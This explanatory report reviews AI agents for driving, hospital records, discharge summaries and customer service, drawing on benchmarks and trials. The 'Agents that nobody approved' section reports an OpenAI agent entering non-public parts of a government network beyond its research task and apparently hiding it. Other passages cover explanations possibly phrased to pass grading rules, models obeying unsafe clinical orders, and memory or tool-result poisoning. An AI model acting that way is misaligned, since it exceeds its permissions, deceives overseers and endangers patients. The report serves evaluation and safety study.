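The researchers took 8 to 12 frames from each approach to a crosswalk or roadside billboard. If errors were independent, a model with a 5.1 percent error rate would make at least one error in 41 percent of ten-frame approaches (1 − 0.949¹⁰). Errors in neighboring frames probably cluster, so fewer approaches would contain an error, but each error would last longer. Clustering is worse for safety because several bad frames in a row can take the car out of its lane, while a single one may hardly move it.

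### Reasons that don't match the trajectory

Even a correct explanation may not match what the car does. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then drive on. In the trajectory, the car stopped halfway and did not move again.

To measure the mismatch, the researchers translated each trajectory into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and used fixed rules to compare these actions with the one named in the explanation. A pair scored 1 if both speed and steering agreed and 0 otherwise, including when the rules couldn't identify a decision in the text. After the model was trained on human examples, its explanation and trajectory agreed in 62 percent of cases.

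NVIDIA then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. At first, the researchers rewarded only the quality of the explanation, which another model graded from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer. They then added a reward for agreement between explanation and trajectory, and finally one for safe trajectories.

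| Training | Distance from the human path | Grade for explanation | Explanation and trajectory agree | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for explanations | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Rewards for explanations and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanations made them much better but made the model less likely to follow them. The trajectories also moved slightly further from human driving, which a reviewer who read only the explanations would have missed. The agreement reward fixed most of the mismatch between explanations and trajectories, but close encounters rose slightly, from 5.8 to 6.2 percent. A model can follow its stated plan even when that plan is dangerous. Only the reward for safe trajectories reduced close encounters substantially.

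With all three rewards, about one case in six still failed the agreement test. The true failure rate may be higher, because the researchers trained the model on the same rules they used to measure agreement. It could have learned to phrase its explanations in ways that the rules accept.

The way researchers produce the training explanations may be part of the problem. NVIDIA criticizes older datasets in which the labeler saw the whole video clip, including what happened after the driver acted. Some of those explanations also cite causes such as sunny weather, which don't explain a particular maneuver. In *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight*, the model that writes the training examples has the correct answer in its instructions when it writes its reasons. The resulting examples are tidy, but they teach a model to justify an answer rather than reach one.

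### Response time

A driving system has to finish each plan before the next is due. NVIDIA's researchers give 100 milliseconds as the typical limit and measured Alpamayo-R1 on one of the company's high-end graphics processors:

| Version | Explanation | Trajectory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | None | 9 ms | 29 ms |
| Explanation, flow-matching decoder | 70 ms | 9 ms | 99 ms |
| Explanation, trajectory written token by token | 70 ms | 222 ms | 312 ms |

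The totals include about 20 milliseconds for processing the images and other input. At 50 kilometers an hour, a car travels 1.4 meters in 99 milliseconds and 4.3 meters in 312 milliseconds. Writing the trajectory one token at a time, much as Agent-Driver does, would take three times as long as the limit allows.

The version with the faster decoder meets the limit with almost no time to spare. Each token of the explanation takes 1.75 milliseconds, so a 41st token would push the total just over 100 milliseconds, and a 60-token explanation would push it to about 134. Complicated scenes may well need longer explanations, and a late plan does the most harm in those scenes.

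Agent-Driver ran on OpenAI's servers, and Mao and colleagues could not measure its response time accurately. One plan can require about a dozen calls to the language model, counting the yes-or-no questions, the choice of functions, the memory search, the reasoning and the planning. Each call has to wait for the one before it.

NVIDIA suggests that future versions could write explanations only in dangerous or ambiguous scenes, which would save time on an empty road. However, the car would need to detect a difficult scene before it started to reason, and the version of Alpamayo-R1 that missed the construction barriers had described the drive as straightforward.

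### Why a good open-loop score can hide crashes

In an open-loop test, the model receives a recording of a human drive and proposes a trajectory, which the tester compares with the path the human took. The next input comes from the recording regardless of what the model proposes. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the model's output moves the car and so determines the next camera images.

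Suppose a model steers slightly too far to the left. In an open-loop test, this counts as an error of a few centimeters, and the model starts the next frame from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, it starts the next frame from its own position, closer to the lane marking, where the camera view is one that rarely occurs in human driving. If that view leads to another small error, the errors may add up and take the car out of its lane within seconds.

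A model can also score well on open-loop tests while ignoring traffic. Mao and colleagues gave one version of their planner only data on the car's own motion. Its average distance from the human path was 0.93 meters, and its collision rate was 0.32 percent. The figures for UniAD, a well-known driving system that uses camera images, were 1.03 meters and 0.31 percent. The planner scored about as well without seeing traffic because a car usually continues roughly as it was going.

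A common scoring method makes the results look even better. NVIDIA often has the model generate six trajectories and counts only the one closest to the human path, but a car on the road has to pick one without knowing which will turn out best. A small version of Alpamayo-R1 was off by 0.96 meters on this measure. In a separate experiment with a model of the same size, the single most likely trajectory was off by 2.12 meters.

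The next table compares open-loop and closed-loop results for two pairs of systems. The first pair is Agent-Driver and VAD, a driving system without a language model. The second pair is two models of equal size that NVIDIA trained on the same data but with different trajectory decoders.

| System | Open-loop distance from the human path | Closed-loop score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.37 m | 64.3 |
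| Agent-Driver | 0.37 m | 57.3 |
| NVIDIA, token-by-token decoder | 0.68 m | 0.59 km between faults |
| NVIDIA, flow-matching decoder | 0.64 m | 1.27 km between faults |

VAD and Agent-Driver are level on open-loop distance, and Agent-Driver has fewer open-loop collisions, 0.09 percent against 0.14. But Agent-Driver had a lower driving score than VAD in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Agent-Driver completed more of each route, 91 percent against 87, so its lower score came from the penalties. The test had only ten routes, and the researchers replaced Agent-Driver's perception networks for it, so the change in ranking may have causes other than closed-loop testing.

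In NVIDIA's cleaner comparison, changing the decoder reduced the open-loop error by only 5 percent but more than doubled the distance between faults (leaving the road or causing a close encounter). The share of trajectories with comfortable acceleration also rose from 44 to 97 percent. Jerky motion barely affects the average distance from the human path.

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest closed-loop test of the group, on 220 routes in CARLA. They tested four vision-language models built for driving (DriveLM, Dolphins, EM-VLM4AD and OmniDrive), which researchers had mostly evaluated with open-loop methods. Depending on the setup, the models completed 2.7 to 13.0 percent of ordinary routes without a violation. In the generated danger scenarios, every model did worse in every setup, with success rates from 2.0 to 10.2 percent. The drop is small because the models already failed most ordinary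 routes.

These figures probably understate what the models can do, because some failures come from the way their commands are translated. The models give high-level commands such as "keep going straight", and the researchers used a second, general-purpose model to turn each command into steering, throttle and brake values. Dolphins completed 10.0 percent of routes with one translator and 2.7 percent with another. When the researchers let DriveLM add a speed to its commands, its success rate rose from 9.1 to 12.5 percent. Even so, no combination of driving model and translator came close to finishing most routes cleanly.

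OmniDrive reached an average completion rate of 86 percent on simple lane-following with a small robot car, but its best result in the simulator was 13 percent. This gap shows how much a closed-loop score depends on the difficulty of the route.

Closed-loop simulators also have limitations. In the one NVIDIA used, other vehicles and pedestrians follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car. If the car brakes early, the vehicle behind may hit it where a human driver would have slowed down, so NVIDIA also reports a score that excludes rear-end encounters. The researchers also discard events after the car has strayed more than four meters from the recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable there. The discarded events may include some of the worst driving.

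### Whether language improves driving

The main argument for putting a language model in the car is that general knowledge may help in rare situations, as in the example of the ball and the child. A model that only imitates human driving is trained on few examples of such situations.

NVIDIA's results give this some support. NVIDIA compared two small versions of the model, trained the same way except that one learned to write explanations and the other produced only trajectories. The explanations reduced the best-of-six error from 0.83 to 0.79 meters (5 percent) on ordinary scenes, and from 0.99 to 0.87 meters (about 12 percent) on a set of difficult scenes.

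But a third version achieved about half of the gain on difficult scenes by writing only a short label for its next action, such as braking or turning, without explaining it. Its error was 0.93 meters. Deciding on a maneuver before drawing the path seems to help in itself, and the stated causes add a similar amount.

These are open-loop results, so the closed-loop test matters more. NVIDIA ran both models through 75 difficult 20-second scenarios, or 25 minutes of driving. The model with explanations left the road in 11 percent of scenarios (plus or minus 2) and the one without in 17 percent (plus or minus 3). The difference is four or five scenarios and is probably real. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 percent, which NVIDIA's summary describes as a 25 percent reduction, but the difference is less than one encounter in 75 scenarios and is smaller than the margins of error of two to three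 percentage points. The distance between events for which the car was to blame hardly changed, from 0.86 kilometers without explanations to 0.87 with them.

Reasoning in words appears to keep the car on the road more often in hard scenes, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents collisions. The scenarios also came from NVIDIA's own recordings, which makes them a weaker test than difficult scenes its fleet has never encountered. The argument about common sense is mostly about those unfamiliar scenes.

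The other argument is that people can read the model's reasons. Agent-Driver is the better example of how this helps. Its records show which objects it queried, which past drive it retrieved and what it planned. An engineer can use them to trace an error back to a network's estimate of which way a bus was facing. The records are useful because each contains the actual input to the next step.

An explanation from Alpamayo-R1 is weaker evidence. Both the explanation and the images feed into the trajectory, which can follow the images regardless of the text. An engineer can still use the explanation to find faults, for example when it leaves out a construction barrier. But a passenger or safety monitor can't rely on it to know that the road is clear. They would need a sensor or program that checks the road without using the model's own account.

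## Clinical agents: from the health record to a summary, query or order

A clinical agent works mainly from the electronic health record, the database in which a hospital keeps each patient's test results, diagnoses, drugs and notes. In one respect its job is easier than that of a driving agent, which has to work out from pixels whether a pedestrian is there. A potassium result is already a dated number in a table, but the clinical agent has to find the right number among hundreds of thousands and use it correctly.

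A doctor normally reads an answer or draft summary before anything happens to the patient, but the pharmacy or laboratory may act on an order before any doctor sees it.

### From a doctor's question to a program

Doctors can use a record system to answer a question if someone has already built a search form or report for it. For other questions, they often need a data engineer. *EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an agent that writes the database code itself. The agent was built on GPT-4, so its scores are out of date, but researchers still use the design. Xiong and colleagues ran their memory experiments on it, and *MedAssist*, a later assistant for reading patient records, uses it to fetch data.

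Suppose a doctor asks how many patients received aspirin within a month of a stroke diagnosis. Answering requires at least two tables, one for diagnoses and one for prescriptions. MIMIC-III, a public set of intensive-care records, has 26 tables covering 46,000 patients. It is one of three datasets that Shi and colleagues used. The agent first gives the model a description of the tables and columns. The model then writes a short note on which ones are relevant, for example that the prescriptions table lists aspirin by name.

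The agent then retrieves four similar past questions from its memory, with the code that answered them. The original EHRAgent compares questions by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one question into the other. Changing "first" to "last" takes only three edits, so a question about a patient's first potassium result looks almost identical to one about the last.

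Next, the model writes a program in Python:

C = LLM(I, T, E, q, B)

Here I is the description of the database, T is the list of tools, E is the set of four examples, q is the question and B is the model's own note. The tools are simple. MedAssist's version has tools to load a table, filter its rows, do arithmetic, work out dates and run a database query.

Ordinary software runs the program and returns either a result or an error message. After an error, the agent sends the model the type, wording and location of the error and asks for the most likely cause. The model then rewrites the program. Shi and colleagues call this "rubber duck debugging", after programmers' habit of explaining their code to a toy duck. The cycle can repeat up to ten times:

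Oₜ = EXECUTE(Cₜ)

Cₜ₊₁ = LLM(DEBUG(Oₜ))

With every part in place, EHRAgent answered 59.0 percent of the MIMIC-III questions correctly. Replacing the programs with plans in plain language lowered the score to 24.6 percent. The score fell to 33.7 percent without the note on relevant tables and to 42.9 percent without the diagnosis of errors. Removing the memory of past cases, which is the part an attacker can poison, lowered the score least, to 51.7 percent.

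### Programs that run but give the wrong answer

For each dataset, Shi and colleagues report how often EHRAgent produced a program that ran and how often its answer was right. The difference is the share of questions for which the program ran but the answer was wrong.

| Dataset | Right answer | Wrong answer from a working program | No working program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59.0% | 26.9% | 14.1% |
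| eICU | 53.1% | 38.6% | 8.3% |
| TREQS | 69.7% | 18.3% | 12.0% |

On all three datasets, EHRAgent gave a wrong answer more often than it visibly failed. On MIMIC-III, 31 percent of its completed answers were wrong, and nothing in them would show a doctor which ones. The debugging cycle does little to prevent such errors because it starts from an error message. If the program in the aspirin example counts prescriptions from the month before the stroke instead of the month after, it runs without error and returns a plausible number.

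The researchers acknowledge that, in clinical settings, it is generally better for an agent to admit failure than to give an incorrect answer. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes a later system, TrustEHRAgent, that estimates its confidence and declines to answer when unsure. Declining to answer helps only if the confidence estimates distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

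Models remain weak at reading tables. *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (Klang, Sorin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about real emergency-department visits, using tables of between 5 and 25 rows and columns. Some runs let the model write code, and others asked it for the number directly. The paper concluded that the models were poor at this kind of administrative work, and its tables were tiny compared with a hospital's.

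These tests measure how often an answer is wrong, which is only the first step toward measuring harm. Each error counts as one failed question, whether it is a wrong count of stroke patients that may spoil a research plan or a wrong answer about one patient's last dose of a blood thinner that could cause bleeding.

### Placing orders in a simulated record

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that write to the health record as well as read it. Two physicians wrote its 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories. The agents work in a simulated record system that holds de-identified data from 100 real patients and uses FHIR, a standard format that most commercial record software supports. An agent can search for patients, conditions, test results and orders, and create new entries. It has eight rounds to finish each task.

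In one type of task, a clinician asks the agent to check a patient's latest potassium level and order a supplement if it is low. The instructions call for 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 below the threshold. If the threshold is 3.5 and the latest result is 3.1, the agent should order 40 units by mouth. It has to pick the newest result, calculate the dose, and send a request with the right patient number, drug code, dose and route. If the level is normal, it should order nothing.

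The 300 tasks divide evenly into queries, which only read the record, and actions, which involve writing to it. These are the results for six of the 12 models:

| Model | Queries | Actions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 85.3% | 54.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 56.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.7% | 54.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.7% | 71.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 38.7% | 64.0% | 51.3% |
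| Gemma2 | 38.7% | 0.0% | 19.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score but failed 69 of the 150 action tasks. Nine of the 12 models did better at reading than at writing. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception, and a hospital that wanted an agent to place orders would have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on the overall score.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors probably score higher, as newer models did on τ-bench's airline tasks. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a hospital could buy in late 2026, but the reason for scoring reading and writing separately still applies.

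Agents sometimes fail for technical rather than medical reasons. The grader fails an agent that sends an invalid request or runs out of rounds, and Gemma2's score of zero on 150 action tasks suggests that it could not produce the required format at all. The changes in a second version of the benchmark also suggest that some failures were technical. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, this version has a revised prompt and built-in tools for calculation and formatting. It also has a memory that adds an instruction after each failure, but this memory again depends on an answer key, which a hospital doesn't have.

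An agent can also have the wrong patient, which better arithmetic and formatting wouldn't fix. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a study of safety checks on clinical models, cites an experiment by Klang's group in which six models made 1.2 million calls to record-system tools. The models often failed to catch mismatched patient identities, and the nurse in the bed-number example would depend on the agent catching them.

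MedAgentBench also does not carry out the agents' orders. Jiang and colleagues never sent the agents' write requests to the simulated record system, because they would then have had to restart it after every task, which takes about 90 seconds. Their software instead reported success to the agent whenever a request was readable, and hand-written rules later checked the contents. A real record system might have rejected an unknown drug code or warned of an allergy, and the agent might then have corrected itself or made things worse.

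*PhysicianBench* (2026) closes this gap by carrying out the orders and then inspecting the record, which can reveal that the agent placed an order twice even if each request looked correct. Its tasks are longer and come from real consultations that a separate panel of physicians checked. They require the agent to find information, reason, place orders and write the note.

Neither benchmark can be used to estimate the rate of patient harm, because both count every failure the same and neither includes a pharmacist or nurse who could catch a wrong order before it reaches the patient. Jiang and colleagues also allow only one attempt per task, so their scores can't show whether an agent would get the same order right every time.

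### Discharge summaries at Stanford

A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and what still needs doing. One Stanford physician estimates that each takes her 15 to 30 minutes to write. Stanford researchers built a system called MedAgentBrief to write the first draft, and began testing it on a 24-bed unit on August 1, 2025 (Stanford University, 2026). For ten weeks, the unit's 11 physicians received a draft for each of their patients by email every morning, which they could use, edit or ignore.

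*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, written by the system's developers, describes the steps MedAgentBrief follows. A language model writes a first draft from the admission notes and the latest progress note. It then goes through the remaining notes in date order, adds what seems important, and tags each new statement with the note it came from. Finally, it checks for claims that the notes don't support. MedAgentBrief follows the same steps each time, so it has much less freedom than an agent that chooses its own tool calls. It also places no orders, so good results from it don't carry over to agents that do.

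The researchers published the results in JAMA Network Open. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the system wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and the physicians used its text in 57 percent of those discharges. They also gave safety feedback on 100 drafts as they stood before editing. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm. Two investigators immediately reviewed the moderate-harm draft and decided that the instruction behind the rating posed no risk.

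They reported omissions in 25 of the 100 drafts, inaccuracies in 20, and hallucinations, or invented statements, in only two. The workflow may explain the difference, because its last pass checks whether the notes support statements in the draft. This is a good way to find invented statements, but it cannot find facts the draft omits from the notes.

The omissions were mostly plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and details that deserved more emphasis. The researchers say that physicians could identify these omissions on review and that none changed an immediate decision about care. This is only partly reassuring, because the count includes only the omissions that somebody noticed. A doctor who took over the patient's care that morning may not notice that a draft leaves out a follow-up scan, even if a colleague who had treated the patient all week might.

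How the drafts were selected for rating is a bigger weakness. Physicians rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40 percent) and 12 of the 165 they didn't use (7 percent). If they ignored some drafts because the text was poor, the worst drafts are mostly missing from the sample. Even with a random sample of 100, the confidence interval around the 88 percent figure would run from about 80 to 93 percent. By the rule of three, finding no severe cases in 100 drafts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent.

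The harm ratings also rest on the physicians' own judgment, which was unreliable about time savings in the same study. More than 65 percent believed that the system saved them time, and almost a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. According to the record system's logs, a typical summary took 10.7 minutes before the trial and 7.8 minutes during it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nobody checked the harm ratings against an independent measure, though they weren't necessarily as far off as the time estimates.

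The physicians did report less exhaustion, with the average score falling from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the ten who answered the survey reported more. The researchers think the benefit comes from reduced mental effort, since a physician starts from a draft instead of writing from scratch.

The trial did not measure patient outcomes, so the 88 percent is not the share of patients who came to no harm. That share is probably higher, because physicians edited the drafts and most omissions matter little. Physicians also leave things out of their own summaries, but the trial had no comparison group to show how often, so a reader can't tell whether 25 omissions in 100 is better or worse than usual.

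*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study at the University of California, San Francisco, had the comparison that Stanford lacked. It compared summaries by a language model with those by physicians for 100 randomly chosen hospital stays from 2019 to 2022. The two were comparable, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025). But these were old cases, and no doctor used the drafts to discharge a patient. Measuring harm would take both this kind of comparison and real use, which Stanford had, along with a record of what happened to patients after they went home.

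### When the instruction itself is unsafe

An agent can read the record correctly and still do harm by carrying out a bad instruction. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tests how often language models do this. In one case, the patient's chart recommends repeat blood tests and a visit to the family doctor within a week of discharge. The model is then asked to skip arranging both, to reduce workload. It must choose one of four actions, two unsafe and two safe, such as checking first or escalating to someone senior.

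The researchers at Mount Sinai in New York used 601 cases. They wrote 50 scenarios and varied them to make 501 cases, and adapted the other 100 from real discharge records. Each request came in a neutral form or with one of six kinds of pressure, such as an order from a superior, a claim of urgency or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. Some runs included a short reminder to verify or escalate if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* reports that the researchers used three wordings of this reminder.

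| Cases | Number | Harmful choices without reminder | Harmful choices with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | 501 | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| From discharge records | 100 | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All | 601 | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The reminder adds only one sentence to the prompt, and it helped 19 of the 20 models. But the models still made a harmful choice in almost a quarter of the runs based on real records.

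The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of cases. Five-sixths of the cases were written scenarios, where the models did much better than on real records, which a hospital's agent would be working with. If written scenarios and real records had counted equally, the rate would have been 28.6 percent without the reminder and 15.9 percent with it. Omar and colleagues suggest that unsafe requests are easier to recognize in a written scenario, whereas in real records they can look like routine instructions.

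Without a reminder, the models made a harmful choice in 14.3 percent of runs when the request was neutral and in 16.0 percent when it came as an order from a superior, a smaller difference than the title might suggest. Most of the problem is that models tend to do what they are asked, whoever is asking. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* reports that pressure raised harmful decisions from 9.6 to 16 percent, but in the Mount Sinai preprint both figures are for orders from a superior, 9.6 percent with the reminder and 16 percent without it.

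The experiment produced 10,096,800 answers by running 20 models ten times on each case under 84 combinations of pressure, wording and reminder. Because the answers reuse the same cases and models, the narrow margin of error on the reminder's benefit (6.4 to 6.5 percentage points) applies only to these cases and models. For a new kind of unsafe request, the relevant sample size is closer to 150, counting the 50 scenarios and 100 records.

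Market Business News, which describes the peer-reviewed version in the journal Communications Medicine, reports that 80.4 percent of the groups of ten identical runs gave the same category of answer every time. In the other groups the category changed, sometimes between safe and harmful. A hospital that tried each instruction only once could easily miss this inconsistency.

The preprint lists proprietary, open-source and medically trained models, while Market Business News says the team tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both report the same results, but the discrepancy matters to a hospital that buys a proprietary product and wants to know whether the study covered anything like it.

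Omar and colleagues argue that even a rate of 8 to 12 percent would be unacceptable in clinical practice. That is true of an agent that carries out orders, but the study doesn't show that such an agent would reach this rate, because the models answered multiple-choice questions and changed no records. They state in the published paper that it doesn't estimate clinical risk in deployed systems. Estimating harm to patients would require knowing how often staff give unsafe instructions, how often someone stops them from being carried out, and how serious the consequences are when nobody does. The researchers also didn't test clinicians on the same cases, and clinicians may give in to a superior too.

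The reminder may make models escalate safe requests too, but the study couldn't measure this because every case contained an unsafe request. A model that escalated everything would have had a perfect score. On a ward, it would send every routine order back to a doctor, and the staff would probably stop using it or approve its questions without reading them.

### Where hospitals use agents

In 2026, hospitals use agents mostly for office work. Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital group based in Utah, told Becker's Hospital Review that one agent had sorted more than 150,000 computer-support requests in five months and that another had resolved about 35,000 human resources questions from staff. Other agents cancel and reschedule appointments by phone, or compare clinical notes with an insurer's requirements for a claim. The hospitals' own executives supplied these figures, which cover volume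 and savings but not errors.

Clinical use is much rarer. An executive at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago said that high-stakes clinical work was "still in the first inning", and Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona was using agents to follow up with patients after discharge and to arrange tests before surgery, but had not extended them to other departments. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* reports that Ochsner Health has agents that continuously review its primary-care patients, and that Duke Health plans to use agents for scheduling and for matching heart patients with clinical trials.

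This caution fits the evidence. In a short review of clinical agents, Ardic (2026) found mainly technical tests, prototypes and conceptual work, with few prospective studies in routine care. The Stanford trial is one of those few, and it tested drafts that a physician had to approve.

The line between office and clinical work is less clear than the executives suggest. An agent that cancels the wrong appointment may delay a cancer check by months. The hospital would probably record this as a scheduling error, and no clinical benchmark would have tested for it.

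### Agents that nobody approved

Hospitals may also have agents that their own IT departments don't know about. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 people responsible for security and AI strategy in healthcare. Seventy-two percent said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Only 28 percent said their organization had agents in production, and another 44 percent said theirs was testing them.

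The first figure means that 72 percent of respondents know of at least some unapproved use, not that 72 percent of agents are unauthorized, and "tools" may include ordinary chatbots. Imprivata, which sells security software to hospitals, commissioned the survey and has an interest in the answer. Still, an organization can't test or monitor an agent it doesn't know it has.

An assistant can expose patient information while working as usual, as a 2024 case in Ontario shows. A meeting assistant from the company Otter joined a video call of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. No attacker was involved and the summary may have been accurate, but the assistant should not have been in the meeting.

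In the other case, an outside agent from OpenAI was researching public data on health spending in Australia in the summer of 2026. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that Bettelheim cites, the agent broke into non-public parts of a government network with information on Medicare, the country's universal health program, and appeared to try to conceal what it had done. In Bettelheim's account, no one had asked the agent to go beyond its harmless research task. The account doesn't mention patients' records.

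The two cases need different defenses. A hospital could have prevented the Ontario leak by approving meeting software in advance and removing former staff from its invitations. An approval process doesn't stop an agent that belongs to someone else, so the owner of the data has to keep it out like any other intruder.

Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, proposes that hospitals give the agents they approve credentials that allow a single task for a limited time. An agent that drafts summaries could then read one patient's notes overnight and do nothing else. This would limit the damage from a wrong tool call or a hijacked agent. But a dosing agent needs permission to order drugs, and limiting how long it has that permission wouldn't prevent it from ordering the wrong dose.

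## Agents that talk with customers, passengers and patients

An agent that talks with people starts from whatever they type or say, which may be vague, incomplete or false, whereas an agent that drafts a discharge summary works from notes clinicians have already written. The conversational agent has to find out what the person wants, ask for anything missing and notice when a claim conflicts with the record. It must also follow the organization's policy and act only for someone entitled to the action. A patient's date of birth is not enough to confirm that a caller is the patient, because an estranged relative may also know it.

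A booking agent that guesses what a customer wants may cancel the wrong flight, so asking questions can prevent mistakes. But asking more questions isn't always safer, because an in-car assistant that asks about everything distracts the driver.

### How one misunderstanding becomes a wrong action

In a hypothetical case, a patient writes to a clinic's agent that she has a meeting on Thursday and wants to move her appointment to next week. The appointment she means is her 3 p.m. phone call with her cardiologist. She also has a blood test at 9 a.m. that day, and the cardiologist needs the result for the call.

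A patient asks an agent to move a call with her cardiologist that clashes with a meeting. The agent looks up her appointments, and the tool returns the call and a blood test, earliest first. The agent wrongly notes that she wants to move the blood test. It uses the scheduling tool to move the test to next Thursday, and the tool reports success. The agent then tells her that her appointment is now next Thursday. She expected that answer, so she doesn't ask which appointment it moved. The cardiologist still phones during her meeting, and has only last month's blood result because the agent moved the new test.

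The lookup, the scheduling tool and the reply all worked, but one written sentence reduced two possible appointments to one. The agent could have prevented this error by asking which appointment she meant, or caught it by naming the blood test in its reply.

This agent follows a pattern called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which researchers at Princeton University and Google introduced in 2022. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result, then writes the next thought. If A is the set of actions an agent can take, ReAct enlarges it to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. Actions from A read or change something outside the model, while thoughts from L only add text to the model's input, where it influences every later step. This helps the agent keep track of a long task, but a mistaken thought about the blood test can affect everything that follows.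 An attacker can also influence later steps by planting false text in the results.

Many newer models have tool calling built in, so developers no longer need to prompt them to write thoughts and actions in a fixed format, as in ReAct. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) reports that built-in tool calling worked better than ReAct in earlier experiments on customer-service tasks. Models that reason before each call still alternate between reasoning and acting, much as ReAct agents do.

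### Customer service and the τ-bench family

Those experiments used τ-bench, which the software company Sierra released in 2024. A language model plays a retail or airline customer and follows a written brief, for example to change a flight or, if the airline doesn't allow that, to cancel and rebook. The agent has the retailer's or airline's policy, along with tools for reading and changing a database. It can't see the brief, so it has to learn what the customer wants by talking with them.

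According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), τ-bench requires the final database to be identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's messages to contain certain information, which a program searches for as exact text. The score therefore doesn't depend on a model's opinion of whether the service was good. But an agent could still pass if it changed the wrong booking and then restored it, or if it gave the right refund amount in a misleading sentence.

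The benchmark has also needed corrections. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 faulty airline tasks, and in December 2025 Princeton withdrew one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test.

In the original tasks, the agent controlled everything it needed to change. In the telecom tasks of Sierra's *τ²-bench* (2025), the customer has tools too, so the agent may have to talk the customer through a repair. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, reports that single-attempt success fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a user instead of acting alone. An agent helping a driver or a patient at home faces the same difficulty, because it often depends on that person to carry out a step and describe the result accurately.

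In March 2026, Sierra added τ-Knowledge, a banking test in which the rules are scattered over 698 documents. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents, according to Sierra's post on the results, *τ-knowledge*. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The agent has to find both policies, recognize that the order of the two requests matters, and refuse when the customer later makes a claim that contradicts policy.

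At launch, the best agent, which used GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 percent of tasks on one attempt. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 37.4 percent on one attempt and 20.6 percent in all four of its runs. GPT-5.2's four-run score was 13.4 percent according to the original paper, *τ-Knowledge* (2026), but 9.3 percent according to the company's post. GPT-5.5's four-run score is therefore either about 1.5 times GPT-5.2's or more than twice as high, and some of the gain may come from a change in the search tools. On the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, leading models regularly complete more than 80 percent on one attempt.

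GPT-5.5 must complete some banking tasks almost every time and others almost never. If it had a 37.4 percent chance of completing each task, it would complete only about 2 percent of them four times in a row, but its actual score is ten times higher. A bank could limit the agent to the tasks it handles reliably only if the bank could recognize those tasks from the customer's opening message.

Even when Sierra gave the models available at launch the relevant documents directly, the best score was still about 40 percent, so finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. Many agents also took the right action and then another that the customer had not agreed to, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card.

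Speech makes the tasks even harder. In *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 completed 85 percent of 278 customer-service tasks in text, while voice agents completed 31 to 51 percent with clear audio. Barres, one of the developers of τ²-bench, wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap to text models in about eight months, but he was comparing them with text models that answer without extended reasoning, a lower standard than GPT-5.

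### Requests that a car assistant can't fulfill

CAR-bench, from researchers at BMW and Augsburg University, tests a simulated assistant with 58 tools for navigation, charging, email, weather and vehicle functions such as windows and lights. The assistant must follow 19 policies, including one to check the weather before opening the sunroof. Of the 240 tasks, 100 are ordinary requests.

In another 90 tasks, the researchers removed a tool, a setting or a piece of data to make the request impossible. For instance, the driver asks for the fastest route to Paris, but the route search returns "unknown". The assistant passes only if it admits that it can't fulfill the request.

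The last 50 requests are ambiguous. If stored information, such as a saved preference for fast routes, resolves the ambiguity, the assistant has to use it. Otherwise, it has to ask the driver. It fails if it guesses wrongly or asks an unnecessary question. Kirmayr and colleagues also count a wrong change to the car as a failure even if the assistant reverses it, because a window or light that changes unexpectedly can distract the driver.

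The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in all three of its runs. The figures come from the CAR-bench leaderboard as of June 2026.

| Model | Ordinary | Impossible | Ambiguous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
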